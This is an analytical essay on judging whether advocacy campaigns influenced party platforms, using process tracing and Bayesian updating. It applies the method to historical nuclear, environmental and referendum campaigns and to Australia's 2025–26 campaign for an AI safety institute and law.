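Evaluators have used process tracing on campaigns somewhat like those for AI safety. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015) draws on studies of Oxfam's health care campaign in Ghana and of the Hunger and Nutrition Commitment Index's effect in Tanzania. The index rates governments much as a scorecard rates parties. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group considers process tracing well suited to advocacy, where experiments are often impossible, but warns that it is no "silver bullet". The method tends to be easier to apply to older campaigns,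 such as those against nuclear weapons, than to Australia's recent one on AI, because archives open and retired drafters talk more freely.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much a trace should change their estimate of the probability that a campaign mattered. A campaign "mattered" if the party would not have put the promise in that platform without the campaign.

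The evaluator starts with a prior, the probability before looking at the traces. Suppose it is 0.2. The evaluator then finds that the pledge repeats the campaign's wording, and judges that this had a 0.4 probability if the campaign mattered and a 0.1 probability if it didn't. The updated probability, or posterior, is:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5

Out of 1,000 such promises, the campaign would have mattered to 200, and 80 of those would repeat its wording. Of the 800 to which it didn't matter, another 80 would repeat the wording. So a promise that repeats the wording is equally likely to come from either group.

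The pledge also came just after a public accident. That timing is more likely if the accident was the real cause, so the evaluator gives it a probability of 0.3 if the campaign mattered and 0.6 if it didn't:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33

The probability falls to one third. The campaign is still a stronger suspect than it was at the start, but it probably wasn't necessary.

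All of these inputs are judgements, and some of them strongly affect the answer. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others the same.

| Change | After the wording | After the accident too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% |
| Prior of 0.05 | 17% | 10% |
| Prior of 0.5 | 80% | 67% |
| Wording is common (0.3 if the campaign didn't matter) | 25% | 14% |
| Wording is very unusual (0.01 if the campaign didn't matter) | 91% | 83% |

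Spending an hour checking where else a phrase appears may therefore be more useful than arguing at length about the prior. But failing to find direct evidence, such as a drafter's email, changes little. If a search would find such an email 10% of the time when the campaign mattered, and never otherwise, finding nothing lowers the probability that the campaign mattered only from 33% to 31%.

Research on lobbying can help in choosing the prior, though no study gives the figure of 0.2. *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that little happened on most of the issues it followed, according to a Cato Institute review of the book. This is a reason to expect few promises, but it doesn't show who deserves credit for the promises that parties do make. In Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014), the political scientist Matt Grossmann writes that policy historians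 credited nearly 300 interest groups with changes in American policy since 1945, but credited fewer than 10% of them with three or more. The most prominent groups tended to have long histories in Washington and large political staffs. So the prior should probably be lower for a new AI group with two employees than for an established union.

The calculation can also go wrong if the evaluator treats related evidence as independent. After an accident, a hurried adviser may copy whatever text is at hand, so copied wording would be weaker evidence that the party needed the campaign's persuasion. The evaluator should therefore estimate the second pair of probabilities given the first piece of evidence. Five newspaper articles based on one press release should count as one piece of evidence.

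Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, treat these numbers as reasonable degrees of belief for someone with limited information, so they needn't be measured frequencies. Some people will find them falsely precise, but Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports Macartan Humphreys's remark that Bayesian analysis makes explicit the judgements researchers had to make anyway. A sceptic can then dispute a single number, such as the 0.1, instead of the whole report. IDS's *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice* (2023) favours a "middle path" that combines the tests with rubrics, which are written scales describing what counts as weak or strong evidence. That is probably enough for most small campaigns, perhaps with a calculation for the one or two traces that matter most.

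### Comparing parties and countries

If four parties received a letter and only one adopted its demand, the evaluator should ask how that party differed from the others. It may have had a sympathetic spokesperson, or it may have been the only one still drafting its platform. If a party that never received the letter made the same promise in the same month, it is more likely that the match with the letter was a coincidence or that both parties got the idea from another source.

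Comparisons between countries can separate a campaign's effect from that of a worldwide event. After an accident that made news everywhere, changes to party platforms in a country with no campaign show roughly what the accident could do by itself. But no two countries match exactly, and campaigners usually go where they expect to win. Even without a local campaign, a party in the comparison country may have read the campaign's letter online.

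With so few parties, these comparisons are most useful for choosing which traces to look for. An evaluator who thinks a party adopted a promise because of a sympathetic spokesperson can check whether she put it into the draft.

### Campaigners' own impact reports

Campaigners know best what they did, but they rarely know what happened inside the party afterwards. They also have donors to satisfy and may sincerely overrate the effect of months of their own work. Politicians, too, may misstate a campaign's influence, crediting it out of politeness or denying it to look decisive.

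In Uganda, the network thought the change to the gorilla fee was a good example of its work. The evaluators tested whether this was only a "subjective impression", as their adviser Barbara Befani explains in IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017). They found that the communities had also been pressing for change, especially since the price of a permit had just gone up. A member of the network also belonged to the wildlife authority, and the authority grew worried when the network's research linked illegal activity in the park to local discontent about the money. The evaluators were not very confident about some parts of this account, because they couldn't interview people who might have given stronger evidence.

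An AI campaign can make its report on its own influence more believable by writing down, before launch, all its demands, how likely it thinks each one is to succeed without a campaign, and what would count as evidence of influence. It can give a dated copy to someone outside the group, then report on every demand, including those that every party rejected. The person who writes the report should get the same fee whatever it concludes.

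The Stanford Social Innovation Review article is more pessimistic. It argues that evaluating particular advocacy projects is almost impossible, and that funders should judge organisations over many years by their ability to adapt. This makes sense for a foundation with dozens of grants, but a funder who relies on an organisation's reputation may reward whichever organisation tells the best stories. A party platform with a known date is also better evidence than most advocacy produces.

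### Cause, timing and content

A campaign can lead a party to make a promise it would never have made, or to make a promise earlier, more specific or stronger than it otherwise would have been.

In the gorilla case, the network "appeared to have accelerated and shaped" the decision, according to IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda*. That finding concerns the decision's timing and content, and the authority might eventually have raised the communities' share without the network.

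Claims about cause, timing and content need different evidence. To show that a campaign caused a commitment, an evaluator has to rule out existing plans and other sources of pressure. The best evidence that the campaign brought a commitment forward would be an internal schedule that had put the subject off until the next platform. Bringing an Australian Labor promise forward by one national conference would gain three years, which is a long time in AI. To show that the campaign changed the content, it may be enough to compare a draft from before the letter with the final text. If "we will support safe AI" became "we will require independent tests before release", and nobody else had asked for those tests, the campaign has a good case for taking credit. That change could be its most valuable achievement, because only the second version can be checked.

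Evaluators disagree about how much they should try to show. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) argues that evaluators should stop trying to measure a campaign's net effect on policy, and instead test whether a clearly defined process took place and say how confident they are that the campaign contributed to it. This is more realistic, but it sets a lower standard. If three groups each persuaded the same drafter, all three contributed, even though the party might have made the same promise if any one of them had been absent. A donor deciding whether to fund a fourth group still needs to know what the party would do without it.

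## Earlier campaigns: nuclear weapons, climate, autonomous weapons and the EU referendum

Campaigners pressed parties on nuclear weapons, the environment and Europe long before frontier AI. This section covers seven campaigns from 1957 to 2025. Most are old enough for researchers to have studied what the parties did, and some of the famous ones look less impressive once the dates are checked.

### The German physicists and the Social Democrats

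On 12 April 1957, 18 West German physicists and chemists, among them the Nobel laureates Max Born, Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, published a declaration in the newspapers. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had just played down "tactical" nuclear weapons as an extension of artillery. The scientists replied that such weapons were as destructive as other atomic bombs (*Göttingen Declaration, April 12, 1957*, 1957). They asked West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind, expressly and voluntarily, and said that none of them would help to make, test or use one (Bopp, Born and colleagues, *Text des Göttinger Manifests*, 1957). This gave them some leverage that most letter signers lack, because a government that wanted its own bomb would have needed people like them.

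The opposition Social Democratic Party (SPD) hardly needed persuading. Its *Aktionsprogramm der Sozialdemokratischen Partei Deutschlands* (1954) had called for general disarmament under international control to protect humanity from nuclear weapons. According to Lorenz's *Protest der Physiker* (2011), by the spring of 1957 the party also opposed nuclear weapons for the West German army and had requested a parliamentary debate on them before the scientists published anything. The party's own reason was that an arms race with East Germany would make reunification less likely.

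The scientists gave the SPD expert backing and a much larger audience. The Bundestag debated the party's question on nuclear weapons on 10 May (Deutscher Bundestag, *209. Sitzung*, 1957). The SPD proposed a resolution that would have kept nuclear weapons out of the army, stopped allies from storing them in West Germany and appealed to the nuclear powers to end their tests. The resolution went further than the scientists' declaration, whose signers had said they did not feel competent to make proposals about the great powers' policies.

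Three parties then addressed the subject in their programmes for the September election. In Lorenz's view, the SPD's programme read like the physicists' wish list. It opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, promised generous subsidies for nuclear energy and included a research council that Heisenberg had demanded. The liberal FDP came out against nuclear weapons for the army and put the slogan "Protect us from the atomic danger!" second in its election manifesto. The GB/BHE, a small party for refugees and expellees, asked for both German states to be free of nuclear weapons.

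The SPD's unusual promise of a research council suggests that its drafters had been listening to physicists, but Heisenberg had promoted the council separately, so they may not have got the idea from the declaration. The FDP is probably the better example of the declaration's influence, because it took up the subject suddenly after April.

West German opposition to nuclear weapons for the army also rose, from 49% a year before the declaration to 64% in April 1957. Lorenz thinks the declaration contributed to this but says nobody can now prove a direct link. Albert Schweitzer, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, broadcast his own warning about nuclear weapons less than two weeks after the declaration. Adenauer thought the two together were especially dangerous to his campaign.

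Adenauer quickly met the scientists, issued a joint statement with them and agreed to hold off acquiring nuclear weapons for some months, during which he had no decision to make about them anyway. He then moved the campaign on to other subjects. His Christian Democrats won 50.2% of the vote, their best result ever, against 31.8% for the SPD, 7.7% for the FDP and 4.6% for the GB/BHE.

The SPD had gained three points since 1953, so the result doesn't show that opposing nuclear weapons lost it votes, only that agreeing with most voters on an issue may not be enough to win. Lorenz argues that these voters feared the Soviet Union more than nuclear weapons, and that many saw the weapons as protection against it. The SPD also didn't seem to stand out for its commitment on the issue, although its leader, Erich Ollenhauer, had called it a question of national destiny.

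#### The campaign of 1958

The SPD tried again after the election, this time with a mass movement. In January 1958, with a state election coming up in North Rhine-Westphalia, the party's executive decided to look for allies against nuclear weapons (Dann 2008, *Eine Sternstunde des Bundestages*). It approached the FDP, the trade unions, church figures and writers, and in March they published an appeal called "Fight Nuclear Death" (*Kampf dem Atomtod*).

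On 25 March, Adenauer's majority in parliament voted to equip the army with "the most modern weapons", including nuclear ones. Protests spread across the country, with about 150,000 people gathering in Hamburg on 17 April and well over 1,000 rallies on May Day. The SPD's conference that May opened with the *Göttingen Cantata*, a stage work about the 18 scientists, and delegates promised to support the movement with all their strength.

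The party also planned referendums on nuclear weapons in states and towns it governed. The federal government challenged them in the Constitutional Court. On 6 July the Christian Democrats won North Rhine-Westphalia by a wide margin, although the SPD's share of the vote also rose. The court ruled against the referendums at the end of the month, and the movement collapsed. Dann writes that none of the organisations involved published an honest account of what had gone wrong.

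Lorenz points out that the scientists behind the declaration brought hardly anyone onto the streets in 1957. The large protests came a year later, after a party had built an organisation and parliament had given people something to protest against. The University of Göttingen presents the declaration as the signal for this movement, which may be true of some of the people who joined it.

#### What was left in the programme

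In November 1959, SPD delegates at Bad Godesberg adopted the *Grundsatzprogramm der Sozialdemokratischen Partei Deutschlands* (1959) by 324 votes to 16. It states that West Germany "may neither produce nor use" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, a position the physicists could have welcomed. It also commits the party to national defence.

The SPD's sentence is weaker than it looks. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. The physicists had also asked the country to renounce possession, a word the sentence does not include.

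The credit may instead belong to Gustav Heinemann, who had left Adenauer's cabinet in 1950 over rearmament and joined the SPD in May 1957. In his diary, he listed support for national defence combined with opposition to nuclear weapons among his contributions to the programme. Dann found little other evidence of his role, and Heinemann's name isn't on the published lists of committee members. He had opposed rearmament for years before the declaration, though he cited the protests that followed it when he spoke in parliament in January 1958. The physicists may therefore have helped him win an argument he was already making.

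The SPD retreated once it got into office. By 1963 the army had launchers for American nuclear warheads, which neither country could fire alone. When the SPD joined the Christian Democrats in government in 1966, it accepted this "dual-key" system, which was very similar to what Adenauer had wanted all along.

West Germany never acquired its own nuclear weapons, but Lorenz calls it a clear exaggeration to credit the 18 scientists with this, as people sometimes do. Adenauer continued secret talks with France and Italy about building a bomb together until Charles de Gaulle ended them in 1958, and the United States would not have allowed an independent German bomb. Lorenz thinks the declaration influenced what the government did for a few months at most. It influenced the programmes of the opposition parties more, but those parties lost the election.

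### Linus Pauling's test-ban petition

In January 1958, the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in over 40 countries, calling for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He had begun by collecting signatures from American scientists the year before. Like most organisers of AI letters, he addressed governments rather than political parties.

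The idea of a nuclear test ban was already part of American politics. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests. Dwight Eisenhower rejected the proposal during the campaign and beat him heavily. By 1960 both parties supported some kind of ban in their platforms. The Democrats wanted to end tests under workable safeguards. The Republicans called for an early agreement to stop tests in the atmosphere, and for other tests to stop once it was possible to verify that they had.

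Pauling deserves little of the credit for the change between the two elections. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and parents later learned that radioactive strontium was getting into milk. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958. By the end of that year the Americans, British and Soviets had all stopped testing and were negotiating in Geneva. The 1960 platforms therefore endorsed a goal that Eisenhower's government was already pursuing.

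The Soviet Union resumed its tests in 1961. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the three governments agreed on a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. It came into force in October 1963, and underground tests continued for decades. The treaty was closer to what the Republicans had written in 1960 than to what the scientists had asked for.

Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons a good deal of credit. Other historians put more weight on the missile crisis, which frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Even on Wittner's account, Pauling's petition was one part of a movement that also included Schweitzer, the marchers in Britain and the American group SANE. Pauling's Nobel Peace Prize reflects his reputation but doesn't show what changed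 the negotiators' minds.

In 1960 a US Senate subcommittee looking for communist influence demanded that Pauling name the people who had helped him collect signatures for the petition, and he refused. Organisers of AI letters who keep lists of anonymous employees may also face demands for the names.

### The nuclear freeze and the 1984 Democratic platform

In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short proposal for a "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Scientists and doctors supported it, but the campaign spread well beyond experts. Hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, marched in New York in June 1982. That November, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze question on the ballot approved it.

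The Democrats' 1980 platform supported ratifying SALT II, a treaty that would have capped American and Soviet long-range weapons. In 1984 the party went much further, promising temporary halts to several kinds of tests and deployments, as long as the Soviet Union did the same, leading to negotiations on a "comprehensive, mutual and verifiable freeze". This wording is very close to the campaign's demand, although the Democrats promised to negotiate a freeze, not to begin with one.

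Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had deteriorated after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and President Reagan was increasing military spending. A Democrat who wanted to oppose him needed a policy on nuclear weapons, and the freeze was simple and popular. But support for it could be shallow. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 and approved money for a new nuclear missile, the MX, later that month.

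The Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 of the 50 states. Polls had regularly found that around seven in ten Americans supported a freeze, so many supporters must have voted for Reagan. The economy was growing strongly, and voters could support the freeze but care more about other issues, which is again the problem of salience. The freeze clearly didn't save Mondale, though it would be wrong to blame it for his defeat.

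The political scientist David Meyer argues in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians took up the freeze in a weaker form, which made them look responsive and took energy out of the movement. Wittner is more positive, and thinks public pressure helped push Reagan towards the arms agreements of his second term. If Wittner is right, the campaign may have had more effect on the Republicans, who rejected its demand, than on the Democrats, who adopted it. This is very hard to test, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and that could also explain the agreements.

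### Environmental ratings and the American parties

The League of Conservation Voters (LCV) began rating members of Congress in the early 1970s. It asked members to vote for stronger environmental laws and told voters which members had done so. The timing was favourable, because an oil spill off California in 1969 had shocked the country and about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970.

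Both parties wanted credit for environmental action, and in their 1972 platform the Republicans boasted about how quickly President Nixon had responded to the environmental crisis. As late as 2008, the Republicans included a section on climate change in their platform and accepted that human economic activity had put more carbon into the atmosphere. By 2016 they were rejecting the Paris climate agreement and describing coal as clean. The Democrats, meanwhile, promised steadily more action on climate change.

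LCV's own scores show the same separation. In the 1970s, many Republicans had good ratings and many Democrats had poor ones. By 2025, the two parties' leaders were at opposite ends of the scale.

If LCV aimed to get both parties to promise environmental protection, it failed. It is much harder to say whether its ratings contributed to the divide. One-sided scores may have put Republicans off, but the parties also moved apart on abortion, guns and taxes, so LCV might simply have recorded a more general split.

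In *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), the political scientist David Karol attributes the partisan divide over the environment to the parties' allies. Environmental groups joined the Democratic coalition, while industries that opposed regulation became more important to the Republicans. On this view, a rating is mostly a way for a group to manage its relationship with its allies. The lesson for AI campaigners is that a group can win a firm commitment from one party and lose the other in the process.

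### The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed it, and newspapers around the world reported it.

The letter appears at first to have succeeded in Germany. In their 2018 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and the SPD rejected autonomous weapons outside human control and said they wanted to outlaw them worldwide. Parties negotiate such agreements after an election to combine their platforms into a plan for government. The SPD, the Greens and the FDP made a similar commitment in 2021.

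But the Christian Democrats and the SPD had already promised much the same in their agreement of late 2013, which said that Germany would work for an international ban on fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. The 2015 letter therefore fails the hoop test for the original promise. At most it helped to keep the promise in later agreements, but I know of no evidence for that.

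An earlier expert letter is more likely to have influenced that agreement. In October 2013, a few weeks before the parties finished negotiating, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published a call by more than 270 scientists and engineers for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had also started that spring, and Germans had been arguing about armed drones for some time. The scientists' call came early enough for negotiators to have read it, but the timing alone doesn't show that any of them did.

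The wording also became narrower. In 2021 the parties rejected "lethal" autonomous weapons that were "completely" outside human control, which leaves out any weapon with a person somewhere in the process. German ministers were more cautious than the 2013 agreement suggests. At the United Nations talks on these weapons in 2017, Germany and France proposed a political declaration instead of the binding treaty that campaigners wanted.

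In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that the international campaign against autonomous weapons borrowed too much from earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, because autonomy is a function that many weapons can have, not a single type of weapon that states can easily give up. Campaigners against dangerous AI models face much the same difficulty when they define what a party should promise to restrict.

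### The People's Pledge and the EU referendum

The People's Pledge, launched in March 2011, was a British cross-party campaign for a referendum on whether to stay in the European Union. Supporters promised to consider candidates' views on a referendum when they voted, and the campaign published the names of MPs who supported one. In April 2012 it organised its own ballot in Thurrock, a closely fought constituency east of London. Turnout was about 30%, and about nine in ten of those who voted wanted a referendum.

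In 2010 the Conservatives promised a referendum only if a future treaty would transfer more powers to the EU. In their 2015 manifesto they promised an in-or-out referendum by the end of 2017, which was what the People's Pledge had asked for.

However, there were other strong pressures for a referendum. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their leader, David Cameron, and voted for one. The eurozone crisis was making the EU look risky. The UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted Britain to leave the EU, was rising in the polls and came second in a by-election in Rotherham in November 2012. Cameron promised the referendum in a speech two months later, more than two years before the manifesto came out. UKIP went on to win the 2014 European election in Britain.

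Political scientists usually explain Cameron's promise by his rebellious MPs and the threat from UKIP, but they disagree about which mattered more. Tim Bale argues in *Who leads and who follows?* (2018) that the Conservatives had encouraged hostility to the EU long before UKIP became a serious rival. The People's Pledge passes the hoop test, since it made its demand well before Cameron's speech, and it may have made rebellion easier for a few MPs. But Cameron would have faced all the main pressures without it.

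The Conservatives changed their platform to promise a referendum, won a majority in 2015 and held the vote in June 2016. Cameron resigned because 52% voted to leave. A future leader who remembers this may be less willing to settle an argument within the party with a firm pledge.

### Zero Hour's climate bill

Zero Hour is the campaign behind a British climate and nature bill that scientists helped to draft. The Green MP Caroline Lucas introduced the first version in September 2020. It would have required the government to plan for Britain's fair share of cutting emissions, including those from imported goods, and to reverse the loss of wildlife. An assembly of ordinary citizens would have advised on how to do it. The campaign asked MPs and candidates to support the bill by name, and well over 100 MPs did. (A later section compares its sign-ups with those of the AI campaign group ControlAI.)

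Labour promised a "Climate and Environment Emergency Bill" in its 2019 manifesto, before Zero Hour's bill existed. It dropped that promise from its 2024 manifesto, which included clean electricity by 2030 but not Zero Hour's bill, although many Labour candidates had supported the bill.

The bill had its best chance after Labour won the 2024 election. Roz Savage, a Liberal Democrat MP, had won the right to introduce a bill and chose this one. After talks with ministers, she agreed not to force a vote on it. On 24 January 2025 the government's MPs voted by 120 to 7 to adjourn the debate, which in practice ended the bill's chances.

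If the aim was a party commitment or a law, the campaign clearly failed. The protests and school strikes of 2019 had faded, most voters worried more about the cost of living, and the new government wanted to build things quickly. A long list of supportive MPs couldn't make up for these obstacles, because British parties vote as blocs.

It is too soon for historians to have a settled view of Zero Hour, but an earlier British campaign offers a contrast. From 2005, Friends of the Earth asked for a law requiring the government to cut emissions every year, and more than 400 MPs signed a motion in favour. Cameron, then leader of the opposition and trying to change his party's image, supported a climate bill. The Labour government introduced its own, which became the Climate Change Act 2008. *Explaining radical policy change* (Neil Carter and Michael Jacobs, 2014) treats competition between the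 two parties as an important cause of the Act. Zero Hour also had many individual supporters, but in 2025 no Conservative leader was trying to outdo Labour on climate.

### Comparing the campaigns

The table records whether each of the seven campaigns had expert signers, a mass movement, a rival party that could take votes and a triggering event. Some entries are debatable because there is no agreed size at which protests become a mass movement.

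| Campaign | Expert signers | Mass movement | Threat from a rival party | Triggering event | What happened to party texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German physicists | Yes | Only from 1958 | No | Adenauer's artillery remark | Three opposition parties adopted related promises |
| Pauling's petition | Yes | Growing | No | Fallout from tests | Both parties supported a ban, after talks had begun |
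| Nuclear freeze | Some | Yes | No | No single event | Democrats adopted it |
| LCV's ratings | No | Yes, at first | No | Oil spill of 1969 | Parties moved apart |
| Autonomous weapons letter | Yes | No | No | None | The promise was already there |
| People's Pledge | No | No | Yes, UKIP | Eurozone crisis | Conservatives adopted it |
| Zero Hour | Yes | Fading | Weak | None | Labour did not adopt it |

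Some campaigns with expert signers succeeded and others failed. The two campaigns that changed no party's text, on autonomous weapons and the climate bill, both had many expert signers. The Conservatives promised a referendum without any comparable appeal from experts. Scientists seem to have been most useful to a party that already agreed with them, as the SPD did, or to a movement that needed a credible technical case.

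The nuclear freeze movement coincided with a change in the Democrats' 1984 platform and is probably the best case here of outsiders getting their own demand into a major party's text. Adopting the demand didn't help the Democrats win. The SPD's 1958 rallies didn't bring it electoral success either, though the party kept its opposition to nuclear weapons in its 1959 programme.

The People's Pledge was the only one of these campaigns to have on its side a rival party that seriously threatened the party it wanted to move. It was also the only one whose demand entered a winning party's manifesto and was then carried out in full. One case is very thin evidence, but it fits the research on party competition and suggests that AI campaigners will find it harder to change party platforms in countries where no party is winning votes on AI safety.

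Triggering events match platform change best, since the two campaigns that had no effect on party texts both lacked one. I would be cautious about this pattern, because something alarming happens in most years, and historians look harder for a trigger when they already know that a party changed its platform than when it didn't.

In 1955, some of the same German scientists signed a similar appeal on the island of Mainau, but it made little impression. Two years later, five months before an election, Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons as a development of artillery, and a declaration with much the same message as the 1955 appeal was front-page news for days. The texts and signers weren't identical, and the 1957 group criticised the chancellor directly, so timing can't explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that a campaign that gets little attention may be worth repeating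 at a better moment.

The Mainau appeal also shows why these cases can't be used to estimate how often campaigns work. Lorenz notes that almost every major German newspaper ran an article on the fiftieth anniversary of the Göttingen declaration, while hardly anyone had marked Mainau's. People remember the letters that caused a stir. In five of the seven cases here, at least one party moved towards the campaign's demand, with or without its help, but this 71% can't be treated as a success rate because nobody has counted the similar campaigns that everyone has forgotten. If there were 93 of them and none moved a party, the true figure would be 5%.

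## Australia, 2025 to 2026: a letter, a scorecard and a change of policy

Before Australia's federal election on 3 May 2025, campaigners asked the parties for an AI safety institute and an AI law. Labor won without promising either. That November its government announced an institute, and a week later it dropped its plans for the law. In November 2026 it promised a narrower law covering only frontier AI. The two demands had different opponents, so each outcome needs its own explanation.

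### What the government was already considering

In mid-2023 a group of specialists called Australians for AI Safety wrote to Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science. They asked the government to recognise that advanced AI could have catastrophic consequences and to support research on making it safe. Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes that November.

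In early 2024 the government was already considering compulsory rules for AI in high-risk settings, either by amending existing regulations or by writing new AI laws, according to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*. That September Husic published a proposals paper with ten "mandatory guardrails" for organisations that develop or use AI. One of its options was an AI Act for the whole economy. In a release from the Australian Government (2024), he said the public wanted stronger protections and "we've heard that, we've listened". The paper also discussed catastrophic harm and loss of control over AI systems, according to *Mandatory Guardrails*, a page by the charity Good Ancestors, which coordinates Australians for AI Safety.

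In May 2024, between those two documents, Australia had signed the Seoul Declaration, which the campaigners treated as a promise to create an institute. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* describes how they pressed for one at a Senate inquiry later that year, with a joint submission from more than 40 experts. Microsoft's witness, Lee Hickin, also saw value in Australia joining the network of national institutes. The independent senator David Pocock said "That seems very doable to me" when he heard how much Britain and Canada spent on their institutes.

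Pocock later recommended an institute, but neither major party took a position on it. The committee's final report, in November 2024, recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI. The committee's Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed. Their *Dissenting report* supported an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws couldn't. They thought an Act would hold back businesses when productivity was barely growing, and they accused the government of having done "absolutely nothing" about AI.

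So the 2025 letter can't have given the government either idea. It could have stopped ministers from forgetting them, or made them act sooner.

### The letter and the scorecard

Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) announced the new letter on 24 March. Its signers included the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, and Paul Salmon, a professor who studies human factors and safety. The letter compared AI with aviation and argued that Australians would hesitate to use AI until they had good reason to think it was safe. This was a shrewd argument to make to a Labor government that hoped AI would raise productivity.

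The campaign also said that Australia was the only country that had signed the Seoul Declaration without creating an institute. That claim is disputable, because Germany and Italy had also signed and neither had a national institute. The campaign was presumably counting the European Union's AI Office as theirs. A minister could also have argued that Australia had broken no promise, because the declaration was loosely worded.

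Good Ancestors had spent a few months preparing the campaign, partly in case the election produced a hung parliament, in which independents could have demanded an institute in return for supporting a government. But Labor won 94 of the 150 seats in the House of Representatives, so it didn't need their support. It still needs other parties' votes in the Senate, so the Greens' support may be more useful when an AI bill arrives than it was in 2025.

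An unlikely mix of parties fully backed both demands, according to Australians for AI Safety's scorecard results of 30 April. They were the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party and Trumpet of Patriots, a populist party funded by the mining billionaire Clive Palmer. Pocock and other independents backed them too. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes".

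Labor got a question mark, although its minister had consulted on an AI Act seven months earlier. The Coalition did reply, saying that Labor had "completely failed to take decisive action", but it gave no position on an institute or an Act. Taylor Hawkins of Foundations for Tomorrow called this "policrastination". The Coalition's question mark fairly reflected its reply, but voters could have learned more if the scorecard had included that Coalition senators had accepted an AI Act only as a last resort.

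The Greens, who also received a tick, may well have been sincere about both of the campaign's demands without making either a priority. Their senators had added their own recommendations to the inquiry's report. When the government later responded, it dealt with two of these under data centres and Australian AI capability, and none under safety.

The 30 April results came three days before polling day, after early voting had begun, which was too late to influence what the parties promised. The scorecard had been online since March, but no major party seems to have adopted either demand during the campaign.

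Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) claims that "tens of thousands" of people used the scorecard, and that this showed AI safety was becoming a national issue. No outsider seems to have checked the figure. Even 50,000 people would be less than 0.3% of Australia's roughly 18 million enrolled voters, and they may have looked up candidates' answers without this affecting their votes. The same release describes the letter's signers as "hundreds" of experts, public figures and concerned citizens, so the number of experts is unclear.

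### An institute, 18 months after Seoul

Husic lost his job after the election. The campaign sent its letter to his successor, Tim Ayres, on Ayres's first day. On 25 November 2025, Ayres and the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced an institute to "evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely actions" against risks, according to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025).

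The campaign had asked for a "well-funded, independent body" to test frontier models, research risks and advise the government. Australia's new AI Safety Institute does those three jobs, but it isn't independent of the government because it is part of the industry department. It works with the country's signals intelligence agency, its national science agency and, under memorandums of understanding, AI companies. In a formal response to the Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) said that the institute "will not be a regulator" and put its funding at A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. Whether that counts as well-funded is a matter of opinion, but it is a small sum for a body that has to keep up with the world's richest technology companies.

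The campaign passes the hoop test because it had asked for an institute many months before the government announced one, but several other possible causes pass too. Australia had signed the Seoul Declaration and was a founding member of the international network of institutes. In December 2024, before the letter, the government had also promised a national AI plan by the end of 2025. An institute was an obvious thing to include in the plan, and ministers announced one a week before the plan came out.

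The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) also claimed some of the credit. Its *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025) welcomed the government's decision to "take up ATSE's recommendation", which the academy had published in a report only the week before. The government almost certainly needed more than a week to settle the plan and its funding, though ministers may have seen the report early or heard the same advice from the academy in private.

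The ministers' language is a little evidence that the campaign had an influence. They said that the institute would reinforce public confidence in AI and help Australians use the technology safely, which is close to the letter's argument about trust. But business groups and pollsters were making that argument too, so the ministers may not have taken it from the letter.

Good Ancestors also says, in a funding appeal, that it had about ten times as many meetings with elected officials as in the previous year, and that the government used its briefs in making internal decisions. It adds that it can't share all its evidence publicly. This is understandable, because advisers won't confide in a group that publishes what they say, but it means donors have to take the most important claims on trust. The appeal lists several policy successes, and the institute isn't among them.

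An evaluator might start with a 20% probability that Australia would have had no institute by the end of 2025 without the campaign. Ten months passed after Seoul without one, then the government announced one eight months after the letter. If that sequence is twice as likely when the campaign mattered as when it didn't, the probability rises to 33%. But the government had set the deadline for its AI plan before the letter, which makes the sequence less surprising even if the campaign didn't matter. If the sequence is only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to 23%. On either guess, the institute would probably have come anyway, but the campaign may well have kept it under consideration.

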